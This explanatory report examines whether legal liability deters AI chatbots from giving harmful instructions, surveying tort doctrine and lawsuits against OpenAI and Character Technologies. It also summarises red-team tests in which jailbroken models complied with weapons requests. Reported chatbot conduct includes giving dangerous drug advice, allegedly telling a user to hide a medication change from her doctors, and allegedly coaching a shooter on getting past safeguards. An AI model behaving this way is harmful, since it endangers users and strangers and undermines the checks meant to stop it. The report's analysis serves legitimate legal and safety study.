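# Whether legal liability for AI outputs reduces harmful instructions such as weapon or drug synthesis

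## The question and the terms it needs

Legal liability for AI outputs is a company's duty to pay for harm, or to accept punishment for it, when something its AI model wrote contributed to that harm. Harmful instructions are text that tells a person how to do something likely to injure someone or to break a serious criminal law, typically making a weapon or a drug. Families, victims and state governments are now suing developers over such text, mainly OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Developers are the companies that train models and decide how they behave.

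The people suing mostly want compensation. Many supporters of liability also hope that a developer facing large bills will build models that give fewer harmful instructions, and that fewer people will get hurt as a result. Deterrence refers to the first of these steps, the effect of expected liability on what a company does before any harm occurs.

Liability gives AI companies a reason to prevent harmful instructions, since they dislike paying damages, but they can also respond in ways that protect nobody. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) warned in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that legal risk could encourage bad technical changes along with good ones, and that very broad liability might make it impossible to release models at all. A user turned away by one chatbot can also try another, a search engine or a library.

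### Three kinds of harmful instruction

Some users want help attacking other people, so the injured person is someone other than the user. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI because, she claims, ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Nobody can blame her or her husband for the shooting, but her case is difficult because the gunman's own decision to kill came between ChatGPT's alleged help and the death. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

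Other users want to make illicit goods, such as drugs. The people at risk are the maker, the neighbours and whoever takes the product, and it is hard to see which of them would sue. A poisoned buyer is unlikely to learn that a chatbot was involved. The maker knows, but would be seeking compensation after committing a serious crime, which courts are reluctant to grant. That leaves the state, whose attorney general can sue under consumer protection law without waiting for an injured buyer to come forward. Texas sued OpenAI under such law in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

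Another category is dangerous advice that leads users to harm themselves, often with no bad intention. The plaintiff is then the user or the user's family. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy blame ChatGPT's advice about her medication for her death (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The developer's obvious reply in these cases is that the user should have known better.

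The effect of that reply depends on the state. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rules with a $100,000 injury. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault, so a victim 1% at fault collects $99,000. Under contributory negligence, the same victim collects nothing. Many states reduce the award in proportion to fault but deny it entirely once the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%. A user whom a jury finds 30% at fault for trusting a chatbot over a doctor would get $70,000 in some states and nothing in others.

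For attacks on others, the amount a developer owes depends on how the state divides damages among wrongdoers. Suppose a blameless victim loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 10% of the fault to the developer and 90% to a gunman who has no money. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim collects $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim may recover everything from any defendant at fault, so the developer pays the full $100,000.

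Jurors' instincts may also matter. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in accidents involving AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and a deletion of business data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some of the blame. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the system, at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some of this is rescaling, since the other parties' percentages have to grow when one party drops out. After adjusting for that, the figure was 27%. One participant who had first put 40% on the company and 15% on the AI system lowered the company's share to 30%.

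The participants were paid, recruited online and judged alone, and no scenario involved a weapon or a drug, so the results are weak evidence of how a real jury would treat a chatbot that helped a killer. The direction of the results is still a problem for deterrence, because when a user follows dangerous advice and is hurt, the user is also the victim, and blame assigned to them in either role reduces what the developer owes.

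### What a lawsuit does

Most of these suits are tort claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes harm the law recognises, and tort law as the body of rules for remedying it. The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. According to the same report, the plaintiff must normally show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. This is hard to show when a web search would have turned up the same information. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable whether or not it was careless, though the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant caused the harm.

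A plaintiff begins a civil suit by filing a complaint, which describes the injury, how the defendant caused it and the remedy the plaintiff wants. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* describes the stages that follow. In discovery, the two sides must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Judges encourage them to settle, and they often do. If the case reaches trial, the plaintiff has to persuade the jury that the defendant is more likely than not responsible, and the jury then sets the damages.

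Many suits end well before that, on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff has no legal claim even if every allegation is true. Laizure's *When can you file a Rule 12(b)(6) motion to dismiss?* illustrates North Carolina's version with a case in which an animal-rights group accused a poultry company of cruelty to chickens. The cruelty statute exempted food production, so the court dismissed the case without deciding how the company had treated the birds. Federal courts apply the same idea with a somewhat different standard. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the Florida State University suit. If the court refuses, the widow will get the chance to prove that ChatGPT helped the gunman. Neither ruling would settle whether it did. For a developer, losing the motion is damaging in itself, because discovery can bring out internal emails and test results.

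A winning plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which make up for the loss. Courts sometimes add punitive damages when the defendant's conduct was especially bad, as the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages Awards* (2010) explains. LSU Law Center's *Punitive Damages* treats compensation as the main purpose of tort law and deterrence as a secondary one. A liability rule could therefore be worth having because it compensates families, even if it had no deterrent effect.

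Regulation sets requirements in advance, such as that a developer test a model before release, and a regulator can penalise a breach even if nobody was hurt. Criminal punishment requires the government to prosecute and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including that the defendant had a guilty state of mind. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between damages and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay in full, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability, but victims who never sue, such as some buyers of drugs made with a chatbot's help, are a reason to favour regulation.

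### How a developer shapes what a model will tell people

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody can check all of it by hand, and Henderson and colleagues note that it includes material on how to hurt people. A model at this stage will generally not decline a request. The developer then trains it to follow instructions, which makes it more useful but also more compliant with dangerous requests. To correct for this, the developer pays people to write good answers, including refusals, and to rate the model's replies, then adjusts the model towards what they preferred. The developer can also have the model rewrite its own drafts to fit a written policy and train it on the results. After release, the developer can add filters, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It can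 also monitor accounts for signs of illicit use and close them. None of these measures is foolproof, and each can also block legitimate questions, a fault known as over-refusal, because a chemistry teacher and a poisoner may word a request in much the same way.

Most of these controls depend on the model running on the developer's own computers, but anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. The policy researcher Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor their use, and that malicious users can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power.

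### The argument for deterrence

Put carefully, the case that liability reduces harm from these instructions rests on four premises.

1. The developer expects to pay when its model's instructions lead to harm.
2. The expected payment exceeds the cost of safeguards.
3. The developer can reduce such outputs and does so, instead of choosing a cheaper response.
4. Fewer such outputs from liable developers mean less harm.

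The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. If four independent premises were each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%.

A developer has several reasons to doubt that it will have to pay damages. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Henderson listed free speech protection, possible immunity under Section 230 (the US statute that shields online services from liability for content others created), and the difficulty of proving that a developer knew about a particular misuse. A developer could also argue that a user who got past its safeguards broke the causal link to the harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, adds that providers limit their liability by contract and that individual cases often cost too much to prove. Injuries that never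 lead to lawsuits weaken the incentive to prevent harm, an effect Shavell formally modeled in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984).

A second weakness in Shavell's model concerns the size of the payment. Lawyers call an injurer that cannot cover the harm it causes judgment-proof. A company with $10 million has no financial reason to treat a $1 billion disaster as worse than a $10 million one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this problem from environmental liability. The largest AI developers can easily pay for one wrongful death. A small company could not pay for many, and the harm from a mass-casualty attack might exceed what even a rich one could cover. The other side of the comparison is the cost of safeguards, which includes both engineers' salaries and the revenue lost when over-refusal drives customers away.

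Even a developer that expects to pay large damages may find something cheaper to do than make its model safer. It could warn users not to rely on the answers, then argue that nobody reasonably did. It could make the model avoid whole subjects, which would stop some harmful instructions but also deny answers to people with legitimate questions. It could also avoid learning whether its model gives harmful answers. Henderson and colleagues worried about this last response in particular, because some claims require proof of what the company knew, and its own efforts to correct a model can supply that proof. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar habit in cyber insurance, where firms facing liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence against themselves.

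The party held liable may also pass the cost on to someone else. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to other companies, which build products on it. Making the developer liable directly raises spending on safety, but it also reduces every company's profits, which leaves less money for safety. The net effect depends on how the costs behave. In one version of the paper's model, the developer passes its liability on through higher access fees and nothing else changes, including safety investment.

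Even if liability leads the major chatbots to give fewer harmful instructions, harm falls only if people who would have used those instructions don't get equivalent help elsewhere. This depends on uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the other sources available. Much of what a model can tell people about hurting others comes from published material in its training data, and for such material uplift may be small. But a capable model can also combine what it has learned into instructions no website contains, or answer a follow-up question that would have stopped a beginner. In those cases a refusal may prevent harm.

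The premises can hold for one kind of instruction and fail for another. Bad medical advice looks like the most favourable case for deterrence. There is a known victim, a family willing to sue and probably a saved conversation. A patient who trusted the chatbot was also not looking for a way to come to harm, so a better answer could well have prevented it. Someone determined to make drugs has good reason to keep looking after a refusal, and if he succeeds there may be no plaintiff. Attacks on others are harder to classify. The victims are sympathetic and the damages could be enormous, but the developer's best defence is that the attacker committed the crime, and how much the chatbot contributed could vary greatly between attacks.

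## Cases in which chatbots gave dangerous instructions

Most of the public record consists of complaints by plaintiffs' lawyers, who quote the parts of the conversations that help their case. The quotations are probably genuine, since OpenAI has its own copies of the conversations and could expose a forgery. Police, prosecutors, judges and OpenAI have confirmed some of the facts. No court has yet decided whether a chatbot's answers caused any of the deaths or injuries in these cases.

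### Drugs and medicines

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old university student in California, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on May 12, 2026. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take a prescription drug for nausea caused by another drug, and that the two drugs, together with alcohol, killed him. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, they also claim that the chatbot never told him the mixture was likely to be fatal, although its replies acknowledged that he was already high.

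The parents' most important allegation for deterrence is that ChatGPT refused to help when Nelson first asked about drugs, and warned him of the risks. He had started using it in 2023 for homework and computer problems. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), his parents allege that this changed after OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o, in 2024. They say ChatGPT then began discussing doses and interactions like a doctor, suggested which drug he should take next, and told him how to obtain illegal ones. It also allegedly stored details of his drug use, which made its suggestions more personal. The parents accuse OpenAI of skipping safety tests to keep up with competitors such as Google.

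If they are right, OpenAI already had a model that declined these questions and replaced it with one that answered them. The company would struggle to argue that it lacked the technical ability to make its chatbot refuse. But one user's history can't establish that the new model caused the change. Nelson may have worded his questions differently by 2024, or built up to them over longer conversations. GPT-4o also did not approve everything he proposed, since one excerpt in the complaint shows it warning him about a dangerous combination. A fair test would put his early questions to GPT-4o and his later ones to the older model. OpenAI is best placed to run that test, and discovery could reveal any similar comparison it made before the launch.

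OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also said that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care and that the company has kept strengthening the chatbot's responses. In these statements, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that ChatGPT gave the answers the parents describe. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, three months before the parents sued, so their suit can't have caused the retirement, although earlier suits over the same model might have.

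Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Law360 reports that her parents sued OpenAI that October, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medication that was keeping her alive. They also allege that it encouraged her to do this without medical supervision and advised her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. If ChatGPT did advise her to hide the change, that may be the worst of the advice, because a doctor was the person most likely to correct the rest.

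EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to the daughter's death. Epilepsy sometimes kills people who take their medication as prescribed, so her parents will need medical evidence as well as chat records. OpenAI maintained in the Nelson case that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and it presumably takes the same position here.

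### Attacks on other people

A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and wounded six. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the shooter information about timing, location and the choice of gun and ammunition. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role. The accused man, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty.

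OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources, and that it did not encourage anything illegal. The company therefore seems to accept that the exchanges took place but to dispute how much they mattered. Its argument is good on some points. For example, Ikner allegedly asked when the area around the student union was busiest, which he could have observed himself as a student there.

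Vandana Joshi, the widow who is suing OpenAI, argues that a question about busy times means something different when the person asking it is also asking about guns. She says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate, which is a different demand from asking it to refuse. A developer that fears suits like hers would invest in spotting and reporting dangerous users, and its model might go on answering each question much as before.

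James Gates, a North Carolina man who survived a sudden, unexplained illness, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that he found a handwritten note listing substances and doses, with reminders to delete conversations and log out of ChatGPT. Screenshots filed with his complaint reportedly show the chatbot answering questions about poisoning someone and concealing it. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* quotes his lawyers calling the result a "personalized plan". OpenAI replied that it had banned the user and given information to the police.

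Prosecutors charged Gates's wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. Nobody has established that she poisoned him or tried to. Even if the screenshots are accurate and ChatGPT's answers were indefensible, she may never have acted on them. To collect damages for his illness, Gates needs to prove both that ChatGPT gave harmful instructions and that they caused the illness.

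### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school. She then killed herself. This is the best documented of the cases because OpenAI has admitted much about it.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. OpenAI sent the account to human reviewers and banned it. The company did not tell the police because it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required. After her name became public, it discovered that she had opened another account, which its system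 for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for reporting and would have reported the original account under the new ones.

Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Turki's *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026) reports that Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. That apology is not an admission about the chatbot's answers, and O'Leary's letter does not describe what ChatGPT told the shooter.

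The plaintiffs and OpenAI give different accounts of those answers. Victims and families have brought 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, and the province of British Columbia sued separately in October. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports the plaintiffs' allegations that ChatGPT helped the shooter make a high-capacity magazine with a 3D printer and generated elaborate mass shooting scenarios. *Mother Jones*, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot also advised her on how to get past its safeguards.

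OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, in a motion that became public on December 7, 2026, the company said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police.

The count of refusals means little without the number of dangerous requests that ChatGPT answered. If 1,800 refusals were 99% of the total, ChatGPT answered about 18 requests. If they were 90%, it answered about 200. Someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers. The figure also creates a difficulty for OpenAI, because a user who receives 1,800 refusals deserves a closer look. How serious that difficulty is depends largely on how many of the refusals came before the June ban and how many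 came on the account that OpenAI missed.

The plaintiffs claim that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI says, however, that she complained about the newer version after several cautious replies and said she would use a different AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to the company. If that is accurate, the safeguards reduced what she got from ChatGPT but did not prevent the attack. It is unclear whether another chatbot gave her what ChatGPT withheld.

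### The order on the chat logs

On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ruled that OpenAI had not given good enough reasons to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret. The company had cited the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a US statute that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the US statute covers ChatGPT. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published so many of the exchanges.

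Corley did let the parties black out references to third parties and operational guidance for making explosives or other weapons, as the plaintiffs had requested. The plaintiffs' amended complaints and briefs became public on December 8. The full logs were not released because Corley gave the two sides time to negotiate over what should stay sealed. Until those negotiations end, the public can't check the excerpts chosen by the plaintiffs or the totals chosen by OpenAI against the full logs.

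The redaction comes closest in these cases to official recognition that a chatbot produced instructions for making weapons, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Corley had to decide only what the public could read, not whether the guidance was accurate, whether a web search would have found it, or whether Van Rootselaar used it. Her victims were shot, so any guidance on explosives probably did not contribute to their deaths. The alleged help with a magazine could have contributed if she carried that magazine in the attack and it let her fire more shots.

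The order may matter more to developers than one would expect from its narrow subject. OpenAI had not lost a motion to dismiss or a trial, yet the most embarrassing parts of the complaint were already on the public docket. Even a developer that expects to win in court has reason to fear such disclosure. It could respond by making its model safer or by fighting harder to seal the next set of logs.

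Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI had earlier filed dozens of motions, in September, arguing that all the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, rather than in the United States.

### Two bombings

On January 1, 2025, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel and died at the scene. The city's sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said six days later that the man had used ChatGPT in planning the explosion. McMahill called it the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had provided information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

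In May 2025, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four other people. The following month, in a court filing in the case against an alleged accomplice, the FBI stated that the bomber had used an AI chat application to research explosives. The filing did not name the application.

Both statements come from investigators who had the men's devices, so they are better evidence that the men used chatbots than a plaintiff's complaint would be. They are poor evidence that the chatbots made the men more capable, because neither McMahill nor the FBI claimed that the bomb would have failed without a chatbot, and a special forces soldier may not have needed much help.

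### What testers got chatbots to say

Tests avoid some of the problems with lawsuits, because the tester chooses the questions and counts every answer. In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to the model then behind ChatGPT, 20 times each. It judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations. The group wrote the prompts and graded the answers itself, and many of the answers it counted were not about drugs.

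In October 2025, NBC News reported that it had used a known trick for defeating safeguards on several OpenAI models, then asked them for help with explosives and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Two open-weight models complied in 243 of 250 attempts, or 97%. Of two smaller models that OpenAI runs on its own computers, o4-mini complied 93% of the time and GPT-5-mini 49%. The full GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, refused all 20 requests. OpenAI replied that such requests break its rules and that it keeps refining its models.

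In the same year, OpenAI offered one model that resisted the trick and others that mostly did not, so the weaker results were not the best the company could do. It has since released newer models, but it cannot recall the open-weight ones that people have already downloaded. The percentages also measure only how often the models complied, and an answer about a biological weapon may still be wrong.

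Nelson's parents allege that GPT-4o was permissive about drugs, and a test by Anthropic, the OpenAI competitor that develops the chatbot Claude, makes their claim easier to believe. In the summer of 2025 the two companies tested each other's models with some of the surrounding safeguards relaxed. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, readily gave detailed help to simulated users who asked about drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI responded that GPT-5, which it released after the tests, resisted misuse better. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, however, and an ordinary ChatGPT user would have faced more safeguards.

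### Whether any suit concerns synthesis

Hardly any of the litigation concerns drug synthesis or chemical or biological weapons, although these dominate discussion of dangerous AI outputs. Nelson's parents are suing over advice on taking drugs, and Wan's over advice on stopping a drug. Joshi's suit concerns the planning of a shooting. Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped someone use a poison, but he does not appear to claim that it taught anyone to make a chemical weapon. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs come closest on weapons, alleging that ChatGPT gave help with a printed gun part and guidance on explosives, which Corley allowed them to black out.

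*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced on October 14, 2026. Many of the accusations resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. The complaints are broad and could well mention weapon or drug synthesis, but that does not seem to be their main subject.

There are at least two explanations for the gap. Chatbots may rarely enable anyone to make these weapons or drugs, either because the models refuse or because the chemistry and biology are difficult even with instructions. Or they may enable some people to make drugs, but neither the buyers nor the makers sue, for the reasons given earlier. The first explanation is much more likely for biological weapons, since a successful attack would be hard to miss. For drugs, the lawsuits are not enough to tell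 which explanation is right.

### What the cases can say about frequency

Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counted the Gates case as the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years. Gates is alive, so at most nine of those cases were homicides. More seriously, a tally of accusations doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers, because it leaves out answers that hurt nobody and injuries that nobody traced to a chatbot.

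So many people use chatbots that lawsuits are a very poor guide to how often chatbots give dangerous answers. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. If one in a million of them received a dangerous answer, that would be 40 people a day, or about 14,600 a year. A handful of lawsuits is consistent with that rate and with much higher or lower ones.

An incident usually leads to a lawsuit only if there is a serious injury, a surviving record of the conversation, a relative who finds it, and a lawyer who thinks the defendant can pay. Deaths are therefore more likely to lead to suits than near misses, and rich companies are more likely to be sued than small ones. This may partly explain OpenAI's prominence in these cases. ChatGPT also has an enormous number of users, so it could easily attract more suits than its rivals even if it were safer. Bernard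 and Hendrix note that the eight states that sued coordinated, shared the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages, so their suits are not eight separate discoveries.

Lawsuits also lag behind the models they concern. Nelson died in 2025 after using a model from 2024, and his parents sued in 2026, after OpenAI had withdrawn the model. Gates's suit concerns the same model. A count of suits filed this year therefore partly reflects how models behaved one or two years ago. Even if liability is making current models safer, the number of new suits could keep rising for some time before it falls.

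## Negligence and product liability claims against developers

People who sue over a chatbot's answers usually bring several claims, since a judge may dismiss one and keep another. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, lists Vandana Joshi's claims against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. They include negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment (giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it).

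To win on negligence, a plaintiff must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it by being careless. She must also prove that the carelessness was a cause in fact of her injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. It must also be a proximate cause, meaning that the injury was not so remote or unexpected that holding the developer responsible would be unfair. Finally, she needs a loss that the law compensates. Under strict product liability, she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she must show that the chatbot is a product and that a defect in it injured her.

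Suppose Maya asks a chatbot how much of one medicine she can safely take with another, follows its answer and ends up in intensive care. Cole asks the same chatbot to help him make a weapon, which he uses to injure a stranger, Ruth. Maya and Ruth each lose $200,000 and sue the developer. The developer's testers had found before release that long conversations could lead the chatbot to give both kinds of answer.

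### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling in this area is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, although the case did not concern weapons or drugs. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. He grew attached to a character from *Game of Thrones* and killed himself in February 2024. Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had supplied the company with computing services and later rehired the founders.

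In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. As on any motion to dismiss, she assumed Garcia's factual allegations were true without deciding whether they were.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which would have ended the product liability claims. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, information or words as products. She therefore treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions" within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms. Conway added that these alleged defects were what made the harmful conversations possible.

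On free speech, Conway held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Garcia's lawyers overstated this ruling in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), where they announced that the outputs are not protected speech, a question she had left open.

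The claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices survived. So did the claims that Google was liable as a component supplier and for aiding and abetting the developer. Conway rejected the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Garcia was neither the target of the conduct nor present for it.

The ruling has little formal weight because it binds no other judge and no appeals court reviewed it. No jury heard the evidence, because the parties announced a settlement in January 2026 on terms that Rinkerman describes as largely undisclosed. A defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free speech group FIRE. Conway denied a request for an early appeal in July 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior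 Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

FIRE calls Conway's analysis of free speech cursory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggested that intermediate wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, but he also expected the ruling to encourage more suits. More suits could add to deterrence even if the ruling turns out to be wrong, since each one that gets past a motion to dismiss exposes the developer to discovery.

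### Duty to users and to strangers

Florida courts ordinarily find a duty to prevent a suicide only when the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that Character Technologies had no physical custody of her son. Conway relied instead on a broader Florida rule, under which people have a duty whenever their activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and they can control that risk. On the facts Garcia alleged, releasing the app to the public was enough to create this duty.

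Maya could easily establish this element, because any developer knows that people ask chatbots about their medicines. Ruth has never used the chatbot, but she is clearly one of the "others" the Florida rule covers, and a developer can foresee that somebody will ask for help with a weapon.

Joshi is suing in a different federal court in Florida, which must apply the same state law but need not follow Conway's reading of it. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. OpenAI also argues, according to Law360, that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Joshi alleges that the gunman's conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning an attack.

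The two sides are arguing about different kinds of foreseeability. It is easy to predict that some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will want help with violence, but much harder to tell which of them mean it. Conway's test seems to require only the general prediction. But US courts have long held that people must avoid causing harm and usually have no duty to protect strangers from other people. It therefore helps OpenAI to present these cases as failures to report a criminal, and the plaintiffs to present ChatGPT as having helped one.

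OpenAI took the same approach in its December 2026 motion in the Tumbler Ridge cases. According to Bot Mutiny, the company denies owing a duty like the one a psychotherapist owes when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That duty goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even though she is not the patient.

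There are good reasons to treat a chatbot company differently from a therapist. A therapist has a limited number of patients, meets them, and is trained to judge who is dangerous. ChatGPT's users write violent things because they are angry, joking or working on a novel. If OpenAI had to report all of them, the police would receive a flood of useless tips and many innocent people would lose their privacy.

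The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI had identified this particular user, since its reviewers examined her account before the company banned it. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province alleges OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police. Survivors who sued in September 2026 call this a "conscious decision", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). If the allegations are true, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that nobody at the company saw the danger.

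Even so, the plaintiffs could lose if a court applied the therapist's duty as it stands. *Tarasoff* involved one intended victim whom the therapist could have identified. The Tumbler Ridge shooter may never have told ChatGPT whom she wanted to attack. The plaintiffs would probably do better to argue for a duty based on what OpenAI did, which was to review the conversations and decide they were bad enough for a ban.

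Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked after his former girlfriend sued. The order protected an identifiable person, but only until a hearing in May. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so complying required almost nothing of the company. The order did not settle whether OpenAI would owe her damages if he attacked her.

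Plaintiffs further from the injury have more difficulty with such claims. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against Meta, Google and other companies over children's mental health. The decision is probably a bigger problem for British Columbia's claim than for the wounded students' claims, because the province, like the school districts, is suing over harm done mainly to other people.

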